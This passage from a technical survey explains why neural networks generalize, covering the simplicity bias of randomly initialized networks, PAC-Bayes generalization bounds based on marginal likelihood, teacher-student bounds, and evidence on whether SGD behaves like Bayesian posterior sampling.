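| α | Probability of one function with K = 0, relative to one with K = 128 | Total probability at K = 128, relative to K = 0 | Half of random networks lie above K = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 × 10^42 | 1/7,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^38 | 1 | 64 |
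| 0.9 | 5 × 10^34 | 7,000 | 118 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 | 126 |
| 0 (no bias) | 1 | 3 × 10^38 | 127 |

At α = 0.9, a simple function is still up to 5 × 10^34 times as probable as a complex one. But the total probability of all functions at a given complexity doubles with every ten bits, so half of all random networks compute functions within ten bits of the maximum. A modest change in the exponent is therefore enough to shift random networks from computing functions of every complexity to computing mostly complex ones. A stronger bias makes complex functions hard to find even when they are needed to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues could not test this case because they found no way to strengthen the bias significantly.

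The measured priors are consistent with this. P(K) was nearly flat with σ_w = 1 but rose steeply towards complex functions with σ_w = 8. At σ_w = 8, each of the simplest functions is an estimated 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but its probability is still only about 3 × 10^(−14). On the table's idealized scale, this advantage corresponds to an α of about 0.65, which would place half of the random networks within three bits of the maximum complexity.

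The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation. Functions this rare could not appear in a sample of 10^8 networks, so Mingard and colleagues extended the measured curves for P(K) and for the number of functions as straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Results from networks with five input bits give the extrapolation some support, because the simplest functions did appear there at σ_w = 8 and P(K) grew exponentially.

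The published paper also makes a stronger claim about the cancellation than the preprint. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues described the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. In the 2025 abstract, it "exactly counteracts" that growth. If there were 2^K functions of complexity K, a histogram that is level to within a factor of ten across 128 bits would put α between about 0.97 and 1.03, which would be close to exact. But the LZ measure stretches the upper end of the scale, giving some 128-bit strings a complexity of 179, so the older wording fits the evidence better.

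### Predicting what training finds

If training samples functions roughly in proportion to the Bayesian posterior, the prior and the data should together predict what it finds. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, the posterior is then

P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m / P(S),

where P(S) also stands for its average. The prior depends only on the network, and (1 − ε)^m only on the target and the amount of data.

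If a function is wrong on four of the 128 inputs, the formula gives it a 13% chance of fitting a training set of 64 examples. The exact chance is 6%, because the 64 training inputs are all different and so cover half of the possible inputs. The supplement also gives the exact formula, but the prediction uses the simpler one.

Summing the posterior over all 2^128 functions is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity. For each level K, they multiplied the measured P(K) by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions at that level with the fewest errors. To find these five, they examined every function with up to five errors, about 276 million for each target, and sampled functions with more errors.

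This shortcut is hard to justify in advance. It treats all functions at a level as if they were as accurate as the best five, although most complex functions are wrong on about half of the inputs. The researchers call it an ansatz and defend it by its results, which barely changed when they used the single best function or the best 50 instead.

They compared the predictions with trained networks for targets with LZ complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It averaged 2.26 between the trained networks with σ_w = 1 and those with σ_w = 8, but only 0.27 and 0.28 between each group and its own predictions. The predicted difference between the two groups comes entirely from the measured prior, because the data term was the same for both values of σ_w.

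However, the predictions are approximate. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and measured distributions. The researchers added t-tests, and the means differed significantly in all but two cases. With 1,000 trained networks per case, even small differences become significant, so this result doesn't contradict the close overall match.

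### A cap on complexity

A further experiment set a maximum complexity K_M and discarded every function above it. The training set had 100 examples, which left 28 inputs unseen, so 2^28 (about 268 million) functions fit the data. These were few enough to check one by one, so the results for the unbiased learner needed no sampling once the cap was high enough to allow a function that fit the data.

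When the cap was below the complexity of the target, the learner usually couldn't fit the training set. The error on unseen inputs was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew roughly in a straight line. A classical bound explains this growth. With confidence 1 − δ, a learner that fits m examples with a function from a class H has an error of at most

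ε ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If H contains about 2^(K_M) functions, each additional bit adds ln 2 / 100, or 0.7 percentage points, to the limit. At 99% confidence, the limit is 25% for K_M = 30 and 74% for K_M = 100. The second limit is too weak to be useful because it is worse than guessing.

For networks with σ_w = 1, raising the cap above the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because these networks almost never found the more complex functions that the higher cap allowed. For chaotic networks, the error could grow as large as the unbiased learner's. In 10,000 samples for one target, the networks with σ_w = 1 found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and those with σ_w = 8 found none below that.

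Mingard and colleagues trained the networks normally and then discarded the functions above the cap, so the cap did not influence training. The experiment therefore shows how much the complex solutions contribute to the error, but not how a network would behave if it had to look for simple ones. When a chaotic network finds only complex solutions, a low cap excludes all of them, and there is nothing to measure.

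The bound also doesn't depend on simplicity, so any sufficiently small class of functions would do. For example, fewer than one in 200 million Boolean functions have exactly 32 ones among their 128 labels, and most of those functions are complex. Restricting a learner to this class would also improve its guarantee. Limiting complexity is a convenient way to get a small class, since lowering the limit by one bit halves the number of functions.

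### More inputs, and photographs

One referee objected that nobody uses ten-layer networks of width 40 on seven bits. In response, the researchers trained networks with 128 input bits, for which there are 2^(2^128) possible functions. They used hidden layers of 256 neurons and training sets of 1,024 to 16,384 examples. Networks with σ_w = 1 or 2 could learn to copy the first bit, but those with larger weights began to do so only with enough data. No network learned a random function with these amounts of data.

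The researchers trained fully connected tanh networks, with hidden layers of 200 neurons, on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR10. Every network fit its whole training set. The error on new images rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, as it had for simple Boolean targets. On MNIST, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 in ten-layer networks shifted the prior strongly towards labellings with a high critical sample ratio (many images near a decision boundary).

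The researchers then made the MNIST target more complex by randomizing 25% or 50% of the training labels. The more strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage, as in the Boolean experiments. This is a useful check because only the labels changed, not the weights or images. But the researchers couldn't calculate the posterior for images, so these results test the explanation less closely than the Boolean ones.

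### What else do larger weights change?

Weight scale also affects how signals pass through a network and how easily it trains, so the prior isn't the only possible cause of the extra errors. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) explains a similar failure without mentioning complexity. It analyses very wide and deep networks with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another.

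In the ordered regime, a training step on one input changes the outputs for all inputs in nearly the same way. This makes it hard to train the network to give them different labels, so training slows as layers are added, but what the network learns carries over to new inputs. In the chaotic regime, a training step on one input barely affects the outputs for others. The network can then fit each example separately, which makes training easy, but its average output on new inputs approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated outputs.

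This analysis rules out the objection that chaotic networks generalize badly because they are hard to train, and all the networks that Mingard and colleagues compared had fit their training data. It also offers a rival explanation, but one that may be imprecise for networks this small. The theory assumes that the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, but *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that it changes considerably in deep chaotic networks. The theory worked for chaotic networks only when they had few layers relative to their width.

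Another explanation involves the optimizer. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) reports that enlarging the first-layer weights of a two-layer network with sine activations could lower its test accuracy to chance while it still fit every training example. The paper attributes this to a change in SGD's implicit regularization, which is its tendency to find some solutions over others without explicit instruction.

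Mingard and colleagues ran several controls that bear on these alternatives:

| Change | Effect on the prior | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Larger weights, ReLU, cross-entropy loss | Very small | Small |
| Larger weights, ReLU, squared-error loss | Very small | Worse |
| Tanh with σ_w below 1 | Slightly weaker bias | No appreciable change |
| Adam, another optimizer, in place of the SGD variant (tanh) | None | Larger weights still harmful |

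The first row is strong evidence that large weights alone aren't the problem. The second row is an exception. Squared-error loss is lowest when outputs are exactly −1 or 1, so the scale of the weights matters more than it does with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as outputs of the right sign grow. The researchers think large weights lead to solutions that separate the two labels only narrowly when trained with squared error. Weight scale can therefore harm generalization even when the prior stays nearly the same, but this can't explain the main experiment, which used cross-entropy.

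The optimizer is a less likely explanation for this pattern. To approximate the Gaussian process posterior, the researchers trained only the last layer of a network with 16,384 neurons per layer. For this model, the trained solutions match Bayesian sampling almost exactly. The distributions of complexity were similar to those of networks with all layers trained, so the pattern doesn't depend on how SGD adjusts the hidden layers.

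None of these controls separates the effect of the prior from the effect of chaos. ReLU networks keep their prior as the weights grow, but they also have no chaotic regime of the same kind. Tanh networks with σ_w below 1 are ordered and have nearly the same prior as at σ_w = 1. In every comparison with cross-entropy loss, the networks with a much weaker bias also had chaotic signals. Random weights also determine where training starts, and a chaotic network nearly always starts from a complex function. It may end at a complex function because such functions fill most of the suitable parameter space, or because training doesn't move it far from its starting point.

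For very wide networks, the prior and the signals can't be separated even in principle, because the correlations between signals determine the prior. One can still ask whether generalization benefits from favoring functions with short descriptions or functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs. Most target functions in the experiments don't distinguish these two possibilities, but a few in the supplement do.

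The five-bit function 1001 repeated eight times outputs 1 when the last two input bits are equal. It has low LZ complexity, but its output changes whenever either of these bits flips, and it never appeared in 10^8 random networks. After training on 16 of the 32 inputs, networks with σ_w = 1 did not generalize well on it. They did well on 0011 repeated eight times, which copies a single bit. The prior predicted generalization better than description length did. With seven bits and 100 training examples, however, the networks learned the corresponding function well, so enough data can make up for a low prior.

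### No free lunch

A bias towards simple functions can't help on every target. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which goes back to work by Schaffer and Wolpert in the 1990s, all learners have the same average error on unseen inputs if every target function counts equally. For two labels, this average is 50%.

Among all Boolean functions that agree with a given set of training labels, exactly half assign 0 to any particular unseen input and half assign 1. Whatever label the learner predicts for that input is therefore correct for half of these functions. This holds for every unseen input and every training set, so every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs across all possible target functions.

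Better performance on simple targets therefore has to come with worse performance on others, but the loss per target can be extremely small because complex functions are so much more numerous. Suppose a learner made no errors on functions with a complexity of up to 64, which are about one in 2^64 of all seven-bit functions. Its average error on the rest would need to rise above 50% by only about 3 × 10^(−18) percentage points, a difference that no experiment could detect on typical complex targets.

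The loss can be much larger on particular targets. With five input bits, networks with σ_w = 1 did worse than chance on parity. Flipping any one bit reverses the parity, so a learner that usually gives similar inputs the same label will tend to be wrong.

The theorem weights all targets equally, which amounts to assuming that the training labels contain no information about the remaining labels. Few people would make this assumption about labelled photographs. Mingard and colleagues therefore conclude that justifying Occam's razor requires some prior knowledge about the data. Knowing only that the target is somewhat less complex than the maximum already excludes most functions.

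Estimates suggest that MNIST images vary in about 15 independent directions, although each has 784 pixels, and that CIFAR10 images vary in about 35, although each has 3,072 colour values. These estimates support the view that the images are simple. They are weaker evidence that the labelling is simple, because images that vary in only a few directions can still have very irregular labels.

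## Can the prior be turned into a generalization bound?

If random networks reproduce the training labels unusually often, that is some evidence that a network's prior suits the data. PAC-Bayes theory turns this evidence into an upper limit on the error on new examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds for most training sets and allows some error.

### From a list of functions to a weighted list

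The classical bound that explains the results with capped complexity, ε ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m, applies to any list of N functions fixed before seeing the data. A function with an error of at least ε fits m independently drawn examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Adding these probabilities over the list gives a probability of at most N × e^(−εm) that at least one such function fits them. Setting this equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

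This calculation divides the risk δ equally among the N functions, but an unequal division works just as well. If each function f gets the share P(f) × δ, the shares still add up to δ, and each function that fits the data has its own limit:

ε(f) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, compare choosing the weights P(f) to betting on the functions that training will find. The generalization bound is lower than it would be with equal weights if the chosen weights favor those functions, and higher if they favor others. The weights can be anything, as long as one chooses them before seeing the training set.

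In the seven-bit Boolean network, constant 0 has a prior probability of about 1%. If a learner finds this function after 64 independently drawn examples, the bound on its error is 14% at 99% confidence. If all 2^128 functions had equal prior probability, the bound would be 146%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

For photographs, no single function has enough prior probability for a bound based on ln(1/P(f)) to work. A function assigns a label to every possible image, and P(f) is the probability of getting all of those labels. But many functions fit the same training set, and if most of them also agree on new images, it hardly matters which one the learner picks. PAC-Bayes theory instead uses the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit, the marginal likelihood P(S).

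### The bound for learners that fit all the data

Consider a learner that draws its function from the Bayesian posterior, as guess-and-check does. A short argument limits its average error:

1. A function f fits a random training set with probability (1 − ε(f))^m. Define a score that equals 1/(1 − ε(f))^m if f fits the training set S and 0 otherwise. Averaged over training sets, this score is 1 (or 0 for a function that is always wrong).
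2. Now average the scores of all functions, weighting each by its prior P(f). The result depends on S, but its average over training sets is still at most 1.
3. A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted score is therefore no more than 1/δ.
4. Dividing by P(S) turns prior weights into posterior weights. The posterior average of 1/(1 − ε(f))^m is thus at most 1/(δ × P(S)).
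5. The curve 1/(1 − ε)^m bends upwards, so its value at the average error is no higher than its average value. Taking logarithms and dividing by m gives −ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a more general theorem by Langford and Seeger, which also covers learners that make training errors or choose functions in some other way. Its extra generality makes the limit slightly higher:

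−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here ε is the probability that a function drawn from the posterior mislabels a new example, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. P(S) is again the marginal likelihood.

For a learner that doesn't sample from the posterior, the general theorem replaces ln(1/P(S)) with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learner's distribution over functions and the prior. Among learners that fit all the data, the one that samples from the posterior has the smallest divergence and therefore the lowest bound. Another learner could have a higher bound even if it makes fewer errors on unseen data.

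With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(2m/δ) is 14.5. If ln(1/P(S)) = 1,000, the right-hand side is 1,014.5/9,999, or 0.1015, and the error is at most 1 − e^(−0.1015) = 9.6%. P(S) is only about 10^(−434) in this case, but that is far larger than 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010), the probability an unbiased prior would give to any set of 10,000 labels.

If the labels are random and P(S) = 2^(−m), then ln(1/P(S)) = 6,931 and the bound on the error is 50%, the error rate of guessing. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, a biased prior can't improve on this for typical random labels, because the average probability of a labelling is 2^(−m) whatever the prior. The bound therefore agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiment on random labels.

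### Estimating the marginal likelihood

Random sampling would almost never reproduce all 10,000 labels, so the researchers estimated P(S) using the kernel from the Gaussian process limit and expectation propagation, as they did for the probabilities of labellings of 1,000 photographs.

The kernel of a fully connected ReLU network has an exact formula. For complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated the kernel by drawing random networks, one for every ten training images, and averaging the products of the signals in the last hidden layer.

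Expectation propagation replaces each condition on the sign of an output with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they are consistent. The computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical maximum at around 100,000 examples.

Large errors in P(S) change the bound only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of P(S). If the true value of ln(1/P(S)) is 1,100 and the estimate is 1,000, then the estimate of P(S) is too high by a factor of about 10^43, but the limit on the generalization error should be 10.5% instead of 9.6%. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities, which makes the limit too low. The limits they computed are therefore estimates of the guaranteed limit and are not themselves guaranteed to hold.

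They list four possible sources of inaccuracy:

- SGD may not find functions in proportion to the posterior.
- Real networks have finite width, unlike the Gaussian process.
- Expectation propagation is approximate.
- The PAC-Bayes limit may be loose even when P(S) is correct.

They consider the evidence very good for the Gaussian process and reasonably good for SGD and expectation propagation. The last item is less serious because a loose bound still holds, whereas an error in any of the first three could put the bound below the true error.

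### The 2018 bounds beside the true errors

The researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR10, and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They merged the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five, so guessing would give an error of 50%. The last column of the table gives the value of ln(1/P(S)) implied by each bound, taking δ as 0.01.

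| Dataset | Network | True error | Bound | Implied ln(1/P(S)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% | 1,400 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1,800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% | 1,900 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% | 2,100 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% | 6,600 |
| CIFAR10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% | 7,300 |

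The bounds rank the datasets correctly by difficulty. They also rank the two networks correctly on MNIST and CIFAR10, while on Fashion-MNIST the networks' true errors are almost equal. The bounds are five to six times the true error on MNIST but only about 1.5 times on CIFAR10.

On CIFAR10, however, the guarantees are almost useless. The bound for the fully connected network is worse than guessing, although the trained network labelled about two-thirds of new images correctly. The implied value of 7,300 is higher than the 6,931 of an unbiased prior, so if the estimate is right, this random network is less likely than coin tosses to produce the actual CIFAR10 labels.

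Valle Pérez and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. The networks still fit every label, but their errors on new images rose steadily, and the bounds rose with them on all three datasets. The estimated P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. The researchers infer that functions that generalize are much more probable than functions that memorize. This evidence is indirect, because it compares different sets of training labels, while the generalization puzzle is about different functions that fit the same labels. The bound addresses the puzzle more directly, since it limits how much of the posterior can belong to functions with a high error.

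### A limit for almost every sample

The 2018 bound covers the average error over the posterior. The average could be low even though one run in twenty produces a very bad network. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore proved a version for individual functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, all but a fraction γ of the posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − ε(f)) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1).

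This follows from step 4 above. If the posterior average of 1/(1 − ε(f))^m is at most 1/(δ × P(S)), then at most a fraction γ of the posterior can have a value more than 1/γ times that limit. The error bound rises only slightly even when γ is very small. In the example with ln(1/P(S)) = 1,000, all but one in a million posterior samples have an error below 9.8%.

Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed seven criteria for a theory that predicts generalization errors, and judged their own bound by them:

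| The predicted error should | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Rise with the complexity of the data | Met |
| Fall correctly as the training set grows | Met |
| Reflect differences between architectures | Met, except for layer width |
| Reflect differences between optimizers | Not met |
| Be close to the true error, and below 100% | Met |
| Be cheap to compute | Partly met |
| Rest on a proof | Met for exact posterior sampling only |

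This bound always meets the requirement of staying below 100%, however small P(S) is, because of the logarithm on its left-hand side. With two labels, 50% is a better threshold, and some of the 2018 bounds for CIFAR10 were close to or above it.

### Why the bound follows the learning curve

A learning curve shows how the error ε(m) falls as the training set size m grows. In many experiments the error is roughly proportional to m^(−α), and the exponent α depends more on the dataset than on the architecture. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that their bound should then fall with the same exponent.

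The proof adds one example at a time. Suppose a posterior sampler that has seen m examples mislabels the next one with probability P_e. Then

P(S with m + 1 examples) = P(S with m examples) × (1 − P_e).

So ln(1/P(S)) is the sum of −ln(1 − P_e) over all the examples, each predicted from the ones before it. When mistakes are rare, each term is close to P_e itself, and the sum is approximately the error added up along the whole learning curve. For an error of b × m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, this sum is about b × m^(1−α) / (1 − α). Dividing by m gives a limit of

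b × m^(−α) / (1 − α),

which is the true error multiplied by 1/(1 − α). If quadrupling the data halves the error, then α = 0.5 and the limit is about twice the error. The factor grows as α approaches 1, so the bound should be loosest on datasets where the error falls fastest. The 2018 results have this pattern, since exponents tend to be smaller for harder datasets. The exact factor requires a further condition on how much P_e varies between examples, but the matching exponent doesn't.

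The same sum explains how the limit can exceed 50% when the true error is 34%. Predicting a label by coin toss adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum. If the posterior gives the correct label a probability of only 1%, that label adds 4.6, nearly seven times as much. A moderate number of confident mistakes can therefore make P(S) smaller than coin tossing would.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the prediction on 19 architectures and five image datasets, again with the classes split into two groups. They trained every network until it fit all its training examples. The exponents of the measured errors clustered by dataset. The exponents of the bounds correlated well with them but had somewhat different values, which the researchers attributed mostly to expectation propagation. Fully connected networks had unusual exponents on two of the datasets. The bound reproduced this deviation, but the researchers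 had no explanation for it.

The bound also tracked the effects of several changes in architecture. Convolutional networks often include pooling steps, which summarize neighbouring signals by their average or their maximum. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, the bound was smallest with average pooling, larger with maximum pooling and largest with no pooling, and the errors followed the same order. The bound also tracked the effect of adding layers to a network trained on MNIST. Among modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, those with smaller bounds generally had smaller errors, but the errors were so similar that the researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining mismatches came from SGD or from their approximations.

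These results are strong evidence that P(S) contains useful information about generalization, but weaker evidence about simplicity. By the argument above, P(S) measures how well the posterior sampler predicts each training label from the others, so it must reflect that sampler's learning curve under any prior. The experiments add the finding that networks trained by gradient descent have similar learning curves. Valle-Pérez and Louis take the agreement as support for the idea that SGD roughly samples the posterior.

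### Comparison with other bounds

For large networks, capacity-based bounds on generalization error usually exceed 100%, even if they also take the input images into account. According to the review by Valle-Pérez and Louis, all the bounds derived from weight norms and classification margins by 2020 had the same problem, and some even rose as the training set grew.

Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds used a distribution over parameters instead of functions. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain error bounds below 100% for networks whose weights receive random noise after training. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that moving from parameters to functions never increases the divergence term in the bound. This is because the parameter-function map is redundant, with an enormous number of parameter settings computing the same function. A distribution concentrated around one trained network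 differs greatly from the prior over parameters, and part of that difference comes from choosing among settings that compute the same function. The bound over functions leaves out this part.

A theory by Bordelon and colleagues (2020) predicted the errors of networks on MNIST more closely than any of these bounds. It uses the kernel's eigenvalues and how the correct labels relate to them. Bordelon and colleagues estimated these from a sample larger than the training set, whereas a bound based on P(S) needs only the training set.

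### Small teachers inside large networks

The estimates of P(S) describe infinitely wide networks and rely on approximations. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, instead proved a generalization bound for networks of finite width. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network exists that labels every example correctly, but nobody has to find or train it. The learner, or "student", is a wider network with the same number of layers that learns by guess-and-check.

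Let p be the probability that a random student computes the teacher's function. Guess-and-check stops after about 1/p draws at most, on average, because by then it has probably drawn the teacher's function, which fits any training set. It is therefore choosing from a random list of about 1/p functions, drawn without looking at the data, and the classical limit for a finite list applies. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

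[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The teacher's function is one of the functions that fit S, so P(S) is at least p. A lower limit on p therefore gives an upper limit on the term ln(1/P(S)) in the PAC-Bayes bound, without requiring a Gaussian process.

To find such a limit, the researchers let each weight and bias take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A wide student computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the rest don't influence them. Each copying neuron needs the right bias, the right weights from the other copying neurons, and zero weights from the rest. All other parameters can take any value. If the construction fixes k parameters, its probability is Q^(−k), so ln(1/p) is at most k × ln Q.

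The count is smaller if each hidden neuron also has a scale factor that multiplies its incoming signal, as in some common normalization methods. Setting the scale and the bias to zero switches a neuron off, provided the activation function maps 0 to 0. This takes two parameters per unwanted neuron instead of one for each of its connections to the copying neurons.

The example has 100 inputs and a student with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The teacher has two hidden layers of ten neurons, and each parameter has four possible values (2 bits). The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an error below 10% with 99% confidence.

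| What the calculation counts | Parameters | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter of the student | 1,103,001 | 15 million |
| Parameters fixed in an ordinary student | 12,021 | 167,000 |
| Parameters fixed in a student with scale factors | 5,112 | 71,000 |
| Every parameter of the teacher | 1,131 | 16,000 |

The student's redundancy reduces the data requirement by a factor of about 90, or more than 200 with scale factors. The extra data still needed for the student's additional width grows only linearly with the width, while the student's parameter count grows quadratically.

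The theorem also supports a version of the volume hypothesis. In the example with scale factors, if the training set has 100,000 examples, students with an error of 10% or more make up less than about 10^(−210) of the students that fit it, unless the training set is extremely unusual.

Berchenko (2024) made a related argument about random trees that compute Boolean functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, which he co-authored, explains that his "naive algorithm" is equivalent to guess-and-check and leads to the same effective list of about 1/p functions. The paper relates both studies and theoretical work by Harel and colleagues (2024) to the volume hypothesis, and says the theoretical results cover simplified cases.

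One simplification is that the weights are restricted to a coarse grid. With four values, a quarter of all random weights are exactly zero, which makes it fairly easy to disconnect a neuron. Using 32 bits per weight requires about 16 times as many examples. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues have a theorem only for two-layer networks, and it assumes that the training examples lie at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. When they drew inputs from a normal distribution, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result was no better than with a grid.

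The existence of a small teacher is a stronger assumption. No network labels even MNIST without test errors, so the size of a perfect teacher is unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues instead calculated how small it would have to be for the theorem to explain the errors of real networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with a test error of about 25%, the teacher could have only 5% of the channels in each layer, or some 159,000 parameters. They consider a network of this size large enough to compute very complex functions, but nobody can confirm that such a teacher exists. They also extend the theorem to imperfect teachers, but the amount of data required then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

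"Simple" here means that a narrow network of the same depth can compute the function. Such a function has a fairly short description, the weights of that network. But a function with a short description isn't always simple in this sense, because a short program that runs for a long time may have no small network equivalent.

### How far can SGD depart from the posterior?

All of these theorems concern a learner that samples from the posterior, which no one does in practice. The version for individual functions also gives a weaker bound for SGD, if SGD finds no set of functions more than B times as often as posterior sampling does. Excluding a fraction γ/B of the posterior then excludes at most a fraction γ of SGD's results, and the numerator of the bound grows by ln B. With 10,000 examples, B = e^100, or about 10^43, raises the bound by no more than one percentage point.

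SGD can therefore differ greatly from the posterior without making the bound useless, and Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that it may not need to follow the posterior closely. But no theorem gives a value of B for real networks, and a region with one part in 10^43 of the posterior is still large compared with a P(S) of 10^(−434). An optimizer could consistently end up in a much smaller region and find functions that generalize far better or far worse than the bound suggests.

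### Where does simplicity enter?

Valle Pérez and colleagues regard the agreement between bounds and errors as good evidence that the bias of the parameter-function map is the main reason neural networks generalize. Yet the PAC-Bayes derivation never relies on simplicity and works for any prior fixed in advance. A prior concentrated on a few patternless functions would give an excellent guarantee if one of them happened to be correct, and a prior of 2^(−K) would give a poor one if the correct function had no short description.

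The bound thus replaces the question of why networks generalize with the question of why P(S) is large for real data. PAC-Bayes theory doesn't justify the premise that real labels are simple, which Sterkenburg and colleagues question, but it lets us test how well a prior matches a particular dataset. For MNIST, the estimated match is good enough to guarantee an error well below that of guessing. For CIFAR10, the fully connected network got most labels right without such a guarantee, so the estimated size of P(S) can't fully explain its success.

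## Does gradient descent follow the prior?

The prior of random networks can explain how trained networks generalize only if training roughly preserves it. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that SGD, started from random parameters and stopped when the network fits the training set S, ends at a network that computes f. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that

P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P(f|S),

where P(f|S) is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that guess-and-check produces.

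The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a common belief that gradient-based training is itself biased towards solutions that generalize well. If this bias is the main reason networks generalize, guess-and-check should generalize much worse than SGD with the same architecture and data.

### A model where the assumption holds exactly

A simple example is a model with two weights that outputs w1 + w2 and has one training example, with a target output of 2. Both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Guess-and-check keeps only the pairs whose sum is 2, to within any chosen tolerance. Gradient descent instead adjusts every pair until the sum is 2. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, because they affect the output equally, so their difference stays constant. For example, gradient descent moves (2, −2) to (3,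 −1).

For independent draws from a bell curve, the sum and the difference are independent of each other, so the pairs that sum to 2 have the same distribution of differences as all the other pairs. Gradient descent keeps each pair's difference and changes its sum to 2, so its results have exactly the same distribution as those of guess-and-check. *Sample-then-optimize Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Linear Models* (Matthews, Hron and colleagues, 2017) proved this for linear regression with any number of weights.

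The result extends to networks so wide that training barely changes their hidden layers, because such networks behave like linear models. In other networks, the hidden layers adapt to patterns in the data, a process called feature learning. In his thesis, Mingard reports that SGD-like optimizers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, and he links cases where this approximation fails to feature learning.

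Another argument for the assumption relies on the noise in SGD, which comes from using a different batch of examples at each step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would work like a standard method of sampling from the posterior if this noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, but real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate (step size) eventually moves randomly near an optimum, and that with suitable settings this motion approximates the posterior. This result describes SGD near one optimum after long training and doesn't predict which of many distant solutions SGD reaches first.

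### Comparing the two probabilities

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) estimated both the probability that SGD finds a given function and the function's Bayesian posterior probability, for networks that classify real data. In the main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to label 10,000 MNIST digits as odd or even. Each function was defined by its labels on 100 test images, so 2^100 functions (about 1.3 × 10^30) fit the training set.

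To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they trained a million networks from different random weights, stopped each one when it first fit all the training images, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. To estimate the posterior, they used the Gaussian process limit. They treated the labels as target outputs of −1 and 1, so the kernel and the training data gave an exact Gaussian distribution for the outputs on the test images. They drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as its label.

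The two estimates were very similar. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior 1.61%. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For each of these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of 10^(−30).

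The two methods agree partly because both have low error. More than half of all functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. Any two learners with error below 2% will mostly find functions from this tiny group.

The agreement within the group is better evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that a few images were much harder than the rest, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly a product of 100 factors, one per image. Five hard images have 2^5 = 32 possible labelings, which would be enough to produce a few dozen common functions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the same images are hard under SGD and the posterior, and to a similar degree.

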